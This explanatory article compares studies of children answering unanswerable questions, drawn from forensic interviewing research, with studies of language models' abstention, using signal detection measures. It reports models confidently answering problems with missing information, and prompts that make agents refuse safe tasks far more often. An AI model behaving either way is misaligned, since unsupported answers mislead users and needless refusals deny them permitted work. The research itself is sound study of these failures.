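# What children's answers to unanswerable questions suggest about training language models to say "I don't know"

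## What is an unanswerable question, and how is good abstention measured?

An unanswerable question is one that a person or system cannot answer correctly because the question makes no sense, rests on a false premise, or requires information they don't have. The right response is to abstain by saying "I don't know", pointing out what is missing, or asking what the questioner means. Young children often give an answer instead, as do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists have studied this habit in children since at least 1980, partly because police officers and courts depend on what children tell interviewers. Machine-learning researchers study it in models as one source of hallucination, the confident statement of false or unsupported claims.

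A well-known example from the child research is the question "Is a jumper angrier than a tree?" (a jumper is a sweater). Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?*, discuss a 1980 study by Hughes and Grieve, whose results suggested that children try to answer such questions rather than ask for clarification. Waterman (2024), looking back in *From the archive*, reported that the consensus among the children was that jumpers are angrier.

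An unanswerable question for a model can also be a mathematics problem with missing information. In the original version of one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from a list running from 1 to 69. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) uses a version that leaves out the starting number, so the answer could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. One model in the paper's illustration assumed that the list held eighteen numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was sound, but nothing in the problem supported that assumption.

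### Four kinds of unanswerable question

The question of whether a jumper is angrier than a tree is nonsensical, because no fact about jumpers or trees would settle it. Another of Waterman's questions, "What do feet have for breakfast?", is nonsensical too. The blackboard problem makes sense and lacks only a detail. People also leave out necessary information when they ask everyday questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

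A question with a false premise assumes something untrue, for instance "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" A bare "I don't know" doesn't correct this mistake, so the best abstention points it out. False premises can be hard to distinguish from missing information. In *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) showed adults a video of a burglary and asked where the robbers said they were going afterwards, though the robbers never said. "They didn't say" is more useful to an interviewer than "I don't know", but adults tend to answer "I don't know" more often.

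Some questions have an answer that others could give but this respondent cannot, such as a historical date the respondent never learned or a proof beyond its ability. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, separate these from flawed questions, because the sensible response to a flawed question is to ask for clarification, while a respondent that lacks knowledge or ability can turn to a search or a calculator. Most of the eighteen models they tested were worse at recognising their own limits than at recognising flawed questions. On knowledge questions, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for identifying flawed questions and 29 for identifying its own gaps, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

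The child studies mostly use nonsense questions and questions about missing information. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Interviewing children and adults*, told two short stories to 23 adults and 128 children aged five to nine, then asked them questions, half of which could be answered from the stories. Half of the answerable questions and half of the unanswerable ones were closed questions, which needed only a yes or no. The rest were wh- questions, which asked for a detail. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, used a classroom event instead of a story. Questions about an event can also belong to the fourth kind, because someone else may know a detail the child never saw.

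Studies of language models cover more kinds of unanswerable question than studies of children do. AbstentionBench, a collection of test questions, covers unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent, but has no category for nonsense questions. Shi and colleagues made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding impossible conditions, asking about an object that isn't in the problem, or deleting the question. Missing information is therefore the main kind of unanswerability that both sets of studies cover.

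An experimenter who tells a child a story controls which details the child hears, but nobody has a comparable record of what a model retained from its training text, and Ren and colleagues could classify a question as beyond a given model only after the model had failed it. Rewriting problems to make them unanswerable also introduces errors. Two of the team checked samples of the rewritten mathematics problems and found that about 87% of those from the better of two rewriting models were properly unanswerable.

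### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the research on children is meant to inform forensic interviews. APSAC's *Forensic Interviewing of Children* (2023), the practice guidelines of an American professional society, defines these as investigative interviews in which a specially trained professional gathers reliable information from a child about alleged maltreatment, exploitation or exposure to violence. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing*, the interviewer usually begins with ground rules and practice at giving a narrative, then asks mainly open questions about the matter of concern, takes a break and follows up on omitted details. The ground rules tell the child that "I don't know" and "I don't understand" are acceptable replies. In the protocol from ISPCAN (2021), an international society for the prevention of child abuse, the child practises the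 rule on a question they can't answer, such as what the interviewer had for breakfast. Newlin, Steele and colleagues (2015), in *Child Forensic Interviewing*, advise against moving too quickly to focused prompts, because a child who feels compelled to answer may go beyond what they remember. Interviewers can't simply avoid unanswerable questions because, as Scoboria and colleagues point out, they rarely know what happened and so can't know which questions the witness can answer.

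Language models acquire their behaviour in stages, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe the following order as typical. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example questions paired with desired responses. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model is trained to give the preferred kind more often. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Shi and colleagues call reinforcement finetuning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A common scoring rule in this stage gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong guess. A developer can also put an instruction in the prompt,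 the text a model receives along with the question. This leaves the trained model unchanged and is the closest counterpart to an interviewer's ground rules.

### Four outcomes, and why one score misleads

A question is answerable or it is not, and the respondent answers or abstains. That gives four outcomes.

| | Respondent answers | Respondent abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Appropriate attempt, though the answer may be wrong | Over-abstention |
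| **Unanswerable question** | Unsupported answer | Correct abstention |

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, call these cells true commitment, false abstention, false commitment and true abstention. A test with only unanswerable questions misses the top row, so a respondent who said "I don't know" to everything would get full marks.

Studies also differ in what they count as abstaining. Shi and colleagues accept only the exact words "I don't know" in the space for the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also count a reply that explains what is missing. Scoboria and colleagues score "I don't know" separately from a statement that the detail was not there. Abstention rates are therefore hard to compare directly across studies, and changes within a study are usually safer evidence.

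Two further measures, coverage and risk, are useful when a respondent can also get answerable questions wrong. Coverage is the share of all questions that the respondent answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 8 of those wrong has 80% coverage and 10% risk.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why neither number means much alone. Suppose Model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while Model B answers 80% and gets 90% right. Model A gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, against 8%), but Model B gives more correct ones (72%, against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because Model B might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident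 about.

Withholding answers at random produces the same illusion. If a model answers 100 questions with 20 errors, and a random half of its answers are withheld, 10 errors remain on average. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions has halved, but the remaining answers are as likely to be wrong as before. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. The best coverage depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

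### Response criterion and discrimination

A respondent may give too many unsupported answers because it cannot tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or because it notices a difference but requires little confidence to answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and memory, offers a way to separate these two causes.

Suppose that every question produces some amount of doubt. Unanswerable questions produce more on average, but the amount varies, so the two sets form overlapping bell curves. The respondent abstains whenever doubt passes a cut-off. That cut-off reflects its response criterion, the level of confidence it requires before answering: a stricter criterion means abstaining at a lower level of doubt. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, whatever the cut-off. Measured in standard deviations (the usual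 unit of spread), it has the symbol d′, read "d-prime":

d′ = z(correct abstention rate) − z(over-abstention rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Its value is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about −1 for 16% and about −2 for 2%.

If an instruction raises correct abstention from 16% to 84% (a z-score change from −1 to +1) by changing only the criterion, the resulting increase in over-abstention depends entirely on d′.

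| Discrimination (d′) | Over-abstention before | Over-abstention after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 2% |

With d′ at 2, the respondent abstains on about one answerable question in six. With d′ at 1 it abstains on half of them, and with d′ at 0 it abstains on answerable questions as often as on unanswerable ones. So a large rise in "I don't know" with few answerable questions lost is evidence that the respondent could already tell the two kinds of question apart, provided the intervention did not itself teach the difference. A sentence giving permission to abstain is unlikely to teach it, but long training on labelled examples may well do so.

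In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this arithmetic to models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They built 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change that means the model should stop or ask. Across seventeen models, d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly equal, at 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to act. Their figures work out to roughly 66% correct abstention and 9% over-abstention for GPT-5.5, and 80% and 19% for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the gap in correct abstention is a difference in criterion, but someone who looked only at the tasks that called for stopping or asking would conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 had better judgment.

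Liu and colleagues also tested adding instructions to the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.7, a strict instruction to check each request and stop if a check failed raised successful abstention from 79% to 93%, but it also raised over-abstention from 19% to 41%, and d′ hardly changed. A mild instruction that permitted the model to ask or decline had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose d′ went from 1.32 to 1.35. The strict instruction raised DeepSeek's d′ to 1.80, but its wording drew on the benchmark's own list of reasons to stop, so it may have included hints about what to look for. With the mild instruction, Gemini 3 Flash's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.72, so a short instruction may sometimes do more than move the criterion.

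Adults in the burglary study behaved similarly. Students who were warned that some questions might have no answer answered fewer of the unanswerable ones, but the substantive answers they gave were no more likely to be correct answers to answerable questions. In a separate experiment, two to four minutes of training in searching memory, considering where a memory came from and weighing confidence did increase that likelihood, without reducing the number of questions students attempted.

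Researchers can also measure discrimination before a model produces any text. Nguyen and colleagues compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. Averaged over ten models and three sets of questions, this comparison ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. These two numbers don't establish Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the models failed to act on available information. If the bell-curve picture holds, 81% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, and a respondent with that d′ and a neutral criterion would answer about 27% of unanswerable questions anyway. A small classifier that they trained on the activity of selected parts of each model gives better support. It chose correctly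 between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, so the models contained information that their own choices didn't use.

The value of d′ depends on the questions as well as the respondent. In the story experiment by Waterman and colleagues, both children and adults performed at ceiling on the answerable questions. Questions that easy produce little doubt, so a respondent can become far more willing to say "I don't know" and still answer all of them correctly. If the questions were about half-remembered details, the same change might replace many correct answers with "I don't know", because a correct answer and a guess would feel much more alike.

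## When do children answer questions that have no answer?

In a 1980 experiment, Hughes and Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions that the researchers called bizarre, and the children almost always replied. Moston (2008), in *Is a Grey heavier than a Green?*, describes the experiment to explain how people questioned about alien abductions come to tell such detailed stories. He quotes three of the questions: "Is red heavier than yellow?", "Is milk bigger than water?" and, about two flies crawling up a wall, "Which fly got to the top first?" The first two are nonsensical, and the third doesn't give enough information to answer it.

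According to Moston, the children used things around them or general knowledge to make the question sensible, then gave a reasoned answer rather than a random one. In his example, someone is asked whether red is heavier than yellow and can see a thick red textbook and a slim yellow paperback. They can answer "yes" and, when asked why, explain that the red book is heavier. The interviewer then has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong with the question. But such an explanation is weak evidence of how a child reached the answer, because a child who picked "yes" at random could invent one afterwards.

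Carey had found something similar with instructions in 1978. She placed a puppet, a glass and a jar of water in front of young children and asked them to give the puppet more water, then less water, then "tiv" water, using a word she had made up. The children responded to "tiv" by pouring water from the jar into the glass or from the glass into the jar. Moston points out that they could do few other things with those objects.

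Adults also answer such questions. Pratt (1990) ran an Australian follow-up on the bizarre questions with both children and adults. The adults seemed puzzled at first, then readily gave reasoned answers with the same underlying structure as the children's. Some treated the questions as a chance for philosophical debate. Those adults had presumably noticed that the questions were odd, so a willing answer doesn't prove that the respondent missed the problem.

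The unanswerable questions that Moston quotes are also easy to reply to. Two need only a "yes" or "no", and the third only a choice between two flies. This may be why the children replied so readily.

### Yes/no questions against open ones

Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, asked five- to eight-year-olds sensible and nonsensical questions. Half of each kind were yes/no questions, and half were open questions with several possible answers. The children answered all the sensible questions appropriately. They tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsensical yes/no questions, but only a small proportion of the nonsensical open ones. Waterman recalls that children were much more likely to call a nonsensical question silly or say they didn't understand when it was open, such as "What do feet have for breakfast?"

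Each child heard nonsensical questions in both formats, so a general eagerness to please adults can't explain the gap. A general inability to recognise nonsense can't explain it either, because three weeks later the same children nearly always judged correctly which questions were silly.

The first experiment was flawed because every nonsensical closed question in it compared two things. "Is a jumper angrier than a tree?" implies that both can be angry and gives the child two options to choose between, so children might have answered because of the comparison rather than the closed format. In a second experiment, Waterman and colleagues therefore made half the nonsensical questions in each format comparisons. Children tried to answer the closed questions whether or not they contained a comparison, and few tried to answer the open ones. Format is the best explanation for this, but some of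 the difference could still come from the particular questions, because a closed question and an open one can't have quite the same content.

Interviewers seldom ask nonsensical questions, but they often ask about details a witness doesn't know, so the 2001 story study is more relevant to their work. Waterman and colleagues found that most of the children, and just over a fifth of the adults, answered "yes" or "no" to closed questions that the stories gave no basis for answering. When a wh- question asked for a missing detail, most children and most adults correctly indicated that they didn't know. The adult figure for closed questions is imprecise because it represents only about five of 23 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to two-fifths. The difference between question types among the children is based on a much larger group.

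These children gave unsupported answers mainly when a question could be answered in one word, and a minority of adults did the same. When a question asked for a missing detail, most of the children did not invent one. "Children fabricate answers" is therefore too broad a summary.

Some of those one-word answers may have been inferences rather than guesses. Suppose a story about a girl's trip to the park never mentions a dog, and an interviewer asks whether she took one. A child could reasonably say "no", because storytellers usually mention the dog if there is one. The same reasoning is risky for a real event, because the child may have been looking the other way.

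### Why a yes/no question is easy to answer without knowing

A closed question supplies the possible answers. According to *She Wanted to Know the Full Story* (2019), a study of how children perceive open and closed questions, a respondent can simply pick one, even when none is correct. A child who doesn't know what someone was wearing can answer "Was he wearing a hat?" with a nod, but would have to make up a garment to answer a wh- question such as "What was he wearing?"

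*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (2025), which compares interview questions written by people and by language models, gives the same explanation in terms of memory. To answer an open question, the child must recall something and put it into words. A yes/no question requires only recognition, which is easier, so children guess more and say "I don't know" less. Both the people and the models sometimes wrote closed questions.

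A guess at a yes/no question is also hard to detect. Suppose a child knows the answers to 60 out of 100 yes/no questions and guesses the rest at random. About 80 answers will be right, and the interviewer can't distinguish the 20 lucky guesses from the 60 answers the child knew. If the questions instead ask for details, and each has ten equally plausible answers, guessing adds only about 4 correct answers and leaves 36 wrong ones. Coverage is 100% in both cases, but risk is 20% with yes/no questions and 36% with the others. Yes/no questions encourage guessing, and they also make the same amount of it look less harmful. Questions about a colour or a number fall in between, because a child can pick from a short list of familiar answers.

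Some yes/no questions are also ambiguous because they imply a second question. An interviewer who asks "Do you remember what he said?" probably wants to hear what he said. A child who replies "yes" may mean only that they remember, or may have missed the implied question.

*The effect of question repetition within interviews* (2006) tested whether asking again exposes a guess. Its 136 participants, aged five, seven and nine, watched a live fifteen-minute presentation. A week later, they were asked twenty questions, three times each, in one interview. Children were more likely to change their response to an unanswerable question than to an answerable one, so inconsistency gives some indication of guessing. But their accuracy on unanswerable questions fell as the questions were repeated. Moston's explanation is that young children take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was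 wrong. If so, an interviewer who asks again after a correct "I don't know" may push the child into answering.

Interviewers can't easily give up closed questions, because young children understand yes/no questions early and often say little in response to open ones. In 1994, McGough and Warren reviewed the questions that child protection workers asked young children and found that 64% were yes/no questions.

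### Yes at two, no at five

The children in Waterman's experiments were at least five, but many younger children tend to say "yes" to yes/no questions. Fritzley's (2000) master's thesis, *Do Young Children Always Say Yes to Yes-No Questions?*, describes an early demonstration. In 1975 Fay asked three-year-olds "El camino real?", Spanish for "the royal road", with a rising intonation. The words were meant to be nonsense to the children, yet 62% replied "yes", apparently in response to the tone alone.

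In four experiments, Fritzley and Lee (2003) asked children aged two to five yes-no questions about objects. Some of the questions contained invented words. Two-year-olds consistently favoured "yes". Four- and five-year-olds had no bias when they could understand the question, but favoured "no" when they couldn't. Results for three-year-olds were mixed. Two later experiments used questions about actions.

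In *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013) tested thirty children at each age from two to five and thirty adult students. An experimenter did something with a familiar object, such as rolling a ball, and asked three questions: "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I twireno the ball?" Each participant saw six actions, three ordinary and three odd, such as kicking a toothbrush. The experimenter told everyone three times that they could say "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

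Two-year-olds tended to say "yes" both to real questions and to questions with invented words such as "twireno". The older children showed no bias on the real questions but tended to say "no" when a word was invented. "I don't know" made up only 1.6% of the children's responses, including those to real questions, where it would usually have been over-abstention. Even if every "I don't know" had been a reply to a question with an invented word, the children would have abstained on only about 5% of those questions. Adults abstained on 43% of them and never on the real ones. Ten of the 30 five-year-olds said "I don't know" at least once, but none of the two-year-olds did.

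Adults said "I don't know" only 43 per cent of the time, even though they had just been told that they could. Most of their other answers were "no", which led Fritzley and colleagues to suggest that "no" can be a way to reject the question. Someone who says "no" to "Did I twireno the ball?" may mean that there is no such thing as twirenoing. Fritzley and colleagues also suggest that children may dislike admitting that they don't understand, or may not realise that they don't. Children may also feel that it is their turn to speak, and choose "no" because they have never heard an adult use the made-up word.

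The same ambiguity affects the finding that children tried to answer three-quarters of nonsensical closed questions. Fritzley and colleagues note that the five- to nine-year-olds in Waterman's studies said "no" to such questions more often than "yes". A "no" to the jumper question is defensible, since something that can't be angry isn't angrier than anything else. So some of the apparent attempts to answer were probably rejections of the question, but researchers can't tell how many from yes/no answers. This is less of a problem for the story study, where the questions made sense and a "no" was a claim about what had happened.

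In the second experiment on actions, Fritzley and colleagues questioned eighty new children immediately and again a week later, without repeating the actions. By then the children had forgotten some of what they saw, and their average score for reproducing the actions had fallen from 2.7 out of 3 to 2.1. Four- and five-year-olds, who had answered the real questions without bias at the first interview, now leaned towards "no" when asked about the odd actions. The children did not say "I don't know" more often; twelve said it in the first interview and seven in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. If forgetting has the same effect in a forensic interview, a child's "no" may sound like a denial when the child has only forgotten.

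### The wording, the interviewer and the country

Nearly all the studies that found a yes bias used positively worded questions, so a child who said "yes" might have been agreeing with the wording. Mehrani and Peterson (2016), in *Interviewing Preschoolers*, tested this possibility in Iran with 177 children aged two to six. In colloquial Persian, a negative question has the same structure as a positive one, and a separate word means "yes, it is" in reply to a negative question, which removes an ambiguity present in English. The children answered 32 questions about eight familiar objects, with eight questions of each of four types. The examples below show each type for a child looking at an apple.

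| Type of question | Correct answer | Average correct out of 8, age two | Average correct out of 8, age six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ("Is it an apple?") | Yes | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Negative ("Isn't it an apple?") | Yes, it is | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Positive ("Is it a pear?") | No | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Negative ("Isn't it a pear?") | No, it isn't | 7.6 | 7.8 |

Two-year-olds did well when the correct answer matched the question's wording ("yes" to a positive question, "no" to a negative one) and badly when it didn't. They scored lowest on negative questions whose answer was "yes", so they can't simply have been saying "yes" to everything. They must also have noticed the negative, because a child who ignored it would have got those questions right. Mehrani and Peterson call this habit of following the wording a compliance tendency, and it weakened with age. They think it may explain some of the conflict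 between studies that reported a bias towards "yes", a bias towards "no", or neither.

However, the children knew the answers to all of these questions, and going along with the wording can't explain why older children say "no" to a positively worded question about twirenoing a ball. By four or five, children seem to respond more selectively to questions they don't understand.

Younger children are somewhat selective too. Okanda (2018), in *Development of preschoolers' abilities to communicate with others using questions*, describes a project in which an experimenter showed Japanese children hybrids such as a giraffe with zebra stripes, gave an opinion about what each one was, and asked whether the child agreed. Two- and three-year-olds tended to say "yes" to ordinary questions about objects but showed no such bias here. Okanda suggests that they agree with an adult when agreement seems reasonable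 but can say "no" when the adult's description plainly doesn't fit.

How older preschoolers answer depends partly on who is asking. In Japan they sometimes showed a bias towards "yes" when an unfamiliar adult questioned them face to face, but Okanda found no such bias when the questioner was a robot, and in some cases found a bias towards "no". Okanda, Kanda and colleagues (2013), in *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers*, cite an earlier experiment in which Japanese four-year-olds showed no yes bias with their own mothers. Okanda attributes the pattern to deference towards strangers. Two- and three-year-olds in Japan favoured "yes" with their mothers as well, so that explanation is less convincing at their age. Waterman also recalls that participants more often admitted ignorance when they believed the interviewer hadn't seen the event.

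According to Okanda, Kanda and colleagues, two- and three-year-olds in Canada, Hungary, Japan and Vietnam show the early yes bias when unfamiliar adults ask about objects. Differences between countries seem to appear later. In Okanda's project, Japanese and Hungarian two- and three-year-olds said "yes" to questions they could answer and to questions with invented words, such as "Is this a domiri?" Five- and six-year-olds in both countries tended to say "I don't know" to the invented words without prompting.

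Okanda contrasts this with the North American results, in which children rarely said "I don't know" even after repeated permission. Adults in Japan and Hungary rated "I don't know" as a better reply than "yes" to a question the respondent couldn't answer, and Okanda suggests that children pick up this attitude from about age five. The comparison relies on separate studies, so differences in procedure could explain part of the contrast. Still, the high rate of yes/no answers in Waterman's experiments may not hold for children of that age everywhere.

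Children also don't always say "I don't know" more often as they grow up. In *The development of the "I don't know" response in early childhood emotion understanding*, Kondo (2022) found that Japanese children said it less often as they aged from three to six. He links the decline to a growing awareness of guessing. Older children may realise that they can make an informed guess about emotions. They can't make one about a domiri, so the two Japanese findings are compatible. A child can become more willing to make informed guesses and also more willing to say "I don't know" when there is nothing to base a guess on.

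## Do children who answer know that they do not know?

A child who answers an unanswerable question may have noticed the problem but replied anyway because the adult asking seemed to expect a reply, or may not have noticed the problem. The difference matters to interviewers because permission to say "I don't know" should help a child who has noticed the problem but can't do much for one who hasn't. In signal detection terms, pressure to reply loosens the response criterion, while poor monitoring reduces discrimination.

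The best-known evidence that children notice when a question makes no sense comes from Waterman and colleagues, who gave children a judgment task after asking them nonsense questions. The children picked out the silly questions almost without error. *Children's Uncertain Responses When Testifying about Alleged Sexual Abuse in Scottish Courts*, a study of trial transcripts, reports that 92–96% of the children who had answered nonsensical questions in that research identified them as silly, and concludes that these children knew this "but guessed anyway".

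The judgment task doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it can't show what the children were thinking when they replied. Children doing the task were told to look for silly questions, which doesn't happen in an ordinary interview. A child may be able to spot nonsense when asked to and still not check for it while answering.

### Who is asking

Children have good reasons to feel that an adult's question requires an answer. *Children's requests for clarification in investigative interviews about suspected sexual abuse* (2015) describes the demand characteristics of an interview as the adult requesting information and the child providing it. Children tend to defer to adults, so they may be uncomfortable correcting an interviewer or failing to answer. They are also used to teachers and parents testing them on things the adults already know.

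Young children may find it odd that an adult would need information from them. Fitneva, Pile Ho and Hatayama (2016), in *Japanese and Canadian Children's Beliefs about Child and Adult Knowledge*, tested 96 children aged four and seven. In both countries, children of both ages could pick out things that adults know and children don't. Only the seven-year-olds also recognised that some knowledge, such as the rules of children's games, is more typical of children. The study tested beliefs about general knowledge rather than memories of an event, but a four-year-old who thinks this way could easily assume that the interviewer already has the answer.

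Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004), in *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, tested whether an interviewer's knowledge of an event affects children's answers. They staged an event for 149 children aged five to nine. An interviewer who had either attended or missed the event asked the children yes/no and wh- questions, half of them unanswerable. The children did consistently well on the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, they were more likely to say "I don't know" when the interviewer had been absent.

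What a child saw doesn't depend on what the interviewer saw. So at least some of the children who gave the better-informed interviewer an unsupported answer must have been able to recognise that they didn't know, and poor monitoring can't fully explain their answers.

Deference may not be the cause. If an adult who attended the event asks what colour the visitor's scarf was, the question is evidence that the visitor wore a scarf and that the child could have seen it. The same question from someone who wasn't there is much weaker evidence. A child who guesses a colour for the first adult and says "I don't know" to the second may be reasoning well about why each adult is asking.

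### Asking again

Repeating a question gives the child another clue about what the adult thinks. Developmental psychologists first argued about this over Piaget's conservation tasks. In one task, an experimenter shows a child two equal rows of counters, asks whether the rows have the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. Children under about seven often say that the longer row now has more, and Piaget concluded that they don't understand that the number stays the same. In 1974, Rose and Blank found that six-year-olds made fewer errors if the experimenter asked only once, after moving the counters. *The effect of question repetition on young children's eyewitness testimony* (Krähenbühl, 2007) describes how Donaldson and Siegal later attributed some of Piaget's results to the repeated question rather than to a lack of understanding.

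It can be reasonable for a child to take a repeated question as a sign of a wrong answer. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, examined recordings of mothers talking at home with children aged two to six. Among the answers that mothers had followed up, 84 could be checked for accuracy. Mothers asked again, without saying whether the child was right, after 8% of the correct answers and 35% of the incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, a repeated question should therefore change a child's odds as follows:

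odds of being wrong after the repeat = odds of being wrong before it × (35% ÷ 8%)

A child who began with even odds that the first answer was wrong would end with odds of more than four to one, or about an 80% chance. This inference works only if the adult knows the correct answer.

Bonawitz and colleagues then had four- and five-year-olds guess which of two cups hid a sticker. The experimenter either looked inside the cups first or said she wouldn't. After the child guessed, she asked "Is that your final guess?" and had the child choose again. When she had looked, 14 of 22 children switched cups, compared with 7 of 22 when she hadn't. In a second experiment, the figures were 12 of 18 and 6 of 18. The groups were small, but the difference was in the same direction in all four of their experiments. About a third of the children switched even when the experimenter knew no more than they did,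 so what the adult knew explains only part of the switching.

These children were all guessing, and one cup did hold the sticker. The same reasoning can mislead a child who has correctly said "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, because the child may infer that there is an answer and that the adult is waiting for it.

Krähenbühl's thesis examined 95 police interviews with children aged four to eleven and found that, on average, a quarter of the questions were repeats. She then arranged for 160 children aged four to nine to watch a talk about dog care, during which a man came in and took the speaker's car keys. A week later, an interviewer asked them 16 questions, each three times. Half were unanswerable, such as what the man's name was. The interviewer had told the children that it didn't matter if they couldn't answer and that they should just say so. Even so, on the repeats they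 responded correctly to only 27% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66% of the answerable ones. They also changed 35% of their responses to unanswerable questions and 24% to answerable ones.

In another experiment, Krähenbühl asked 156 children of the same ages eight wh- questions, each five times in slightly different words. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell over the first two repeats and then levelled off, while accuracy on the answerable questions dipped and recovered. Some children must therefore have replaced a correct "I don't know" with an answer, although they had learned nothing new about the event. Krähenbühl concluded that children are unwilling to say "I don't know" more than once or twice. Few children challenged the interviewer. One five-year-old asked why she kept talking about "the same stuff again and again and again", but carried on answering.

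In the experiment with 160 children, responses changed 16% of the time when the interviewer repeated a question word for word, and 38–40% of the time when she turned an open question into a closed one or a closed one into an open one. This suggests that children did not change their answers mainly because they took the repeat as a sign that they had been wrong, since exact repeats should then have had the strongest effect. The interviewer might first ask how many chickens there were in a story from the talk, and later ask "Were there 10 chickens in all?" A child who had said "seven" or "I don't know" could now say "yes". Children did worst on unanswerable questions that changed from open to closed, with 16% correct on the first repeat and 11% on the second. Much of the harm in this experiment seems to have come from the closed format.

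An earlier experiment by Poole and White (1991) fits this reading. Adults and children aged four, six and eight watched two people argue over a pen, then answered seven questions three times in one interview. Repetition reduced accuracy mainly on the closed questions. The adults were less consistent than the six- and eight-year-olds. Krähenbühl suggests this was because one question was about someone's occupation, and the adults knew enough about jobs to speculate.

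To avoid suggesting that the first answer was wrong, Howie, Sheehan and colleagues (2004) told half of the children that the interviewer had to repeat questions because of trouble with the recording. Four- and five-year-olds who heard this explanation changed fewer correct answers to incorrect ones, as we would expect if they had been taking repetition as criticism. The explanation didn't affect how often children said "I don't know". But the study included no unanswerable questions, so a similar explanation might still help children keep to a correct "I don't know".

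### Knowing that you haven't seen

Younger children also make mistakes that are hard to blame on the questioner. In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) tested 92 Austrian children aged from just under three to seven. An experimenter hid a toy in a box behind a screen and asked, "Do you know now which toy is inside or do you not know?" In one version, the child had seen no toys beforehand. In another, the child had seen and named two toys and knew that one of them was going into the box, but not which one. In a third, the child looked into the box. The correct response was to admit not knowing in the first two versions and to claim to know in the third. The table gives the share of correct responses.

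| Age | Saw no toys | Saw two toys, but not which went in | Saw the toy in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97% | 22% | 88% |
| 4 | 84% | 31% | 97% |
| 5 | 80% | 35% | 100% |
| 6 | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Children who had seen no toys readily told an adult that they didn't know, even though the adult had hidden the toy and obviously knew. The question made this easy by offering "do you not know" as one of two options, which interviewers' questions rarely do. But when children had seen two toys, the question was worded the same way, and most of those under six claimed to know which toy was in the box.

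Most children under six also stood by their claim to know. When the experimenter asked whether they really knew or were just guessing, only 5 of the 45 who had claimed to know admitted they were guessing, compared with 21 of 23 six- and seven-year-olds. This second question gave any child who had named a toy on impulse a chance to take it back.

Rohwer and colleagues considered two explanations. A young child might weigh the risk of being wrong and decide that guessing between two toys is safe enough. Or the child might check only whether a plausible answer comes easily to mind, and mistake that ease for knowledge. The researchers call this a feeling of competence. To test which explanation was right, they showed 101 children two, three, five or ten toys before hiding one. The chance of a wrong guess rose from 50% to 90%, so children who weighed the risk should have become much more cautious,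 but the number of toys made no significant difference at any age. This favours the feeling of competence, because a child can think of a toy as easily after seeing ten as after seeing two.

Preschoolers judge other people's knowledge better than their own. In a 1987 experiment, Sodian and Wimmer moved one of two differently coloured balls into a bag without letting the child see which. Half of the four-year-olds claimed to know the ball's colour. When a puppet was in the same position, only a quarter of four-year-olds said that the puppet knew, and no five- or six-year-old did. Kloo et al. (2020), in *Knowing minds*, suggest that insight into one's own knowledge and into other people's may develop together, since both depend on understanding that knowledge requires access to information. The puppet results complicate this idea, because children seem to apply the rule "if you didn't see it,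 you don't know it" to others while judging themselves by how easily an answer comes to mind.

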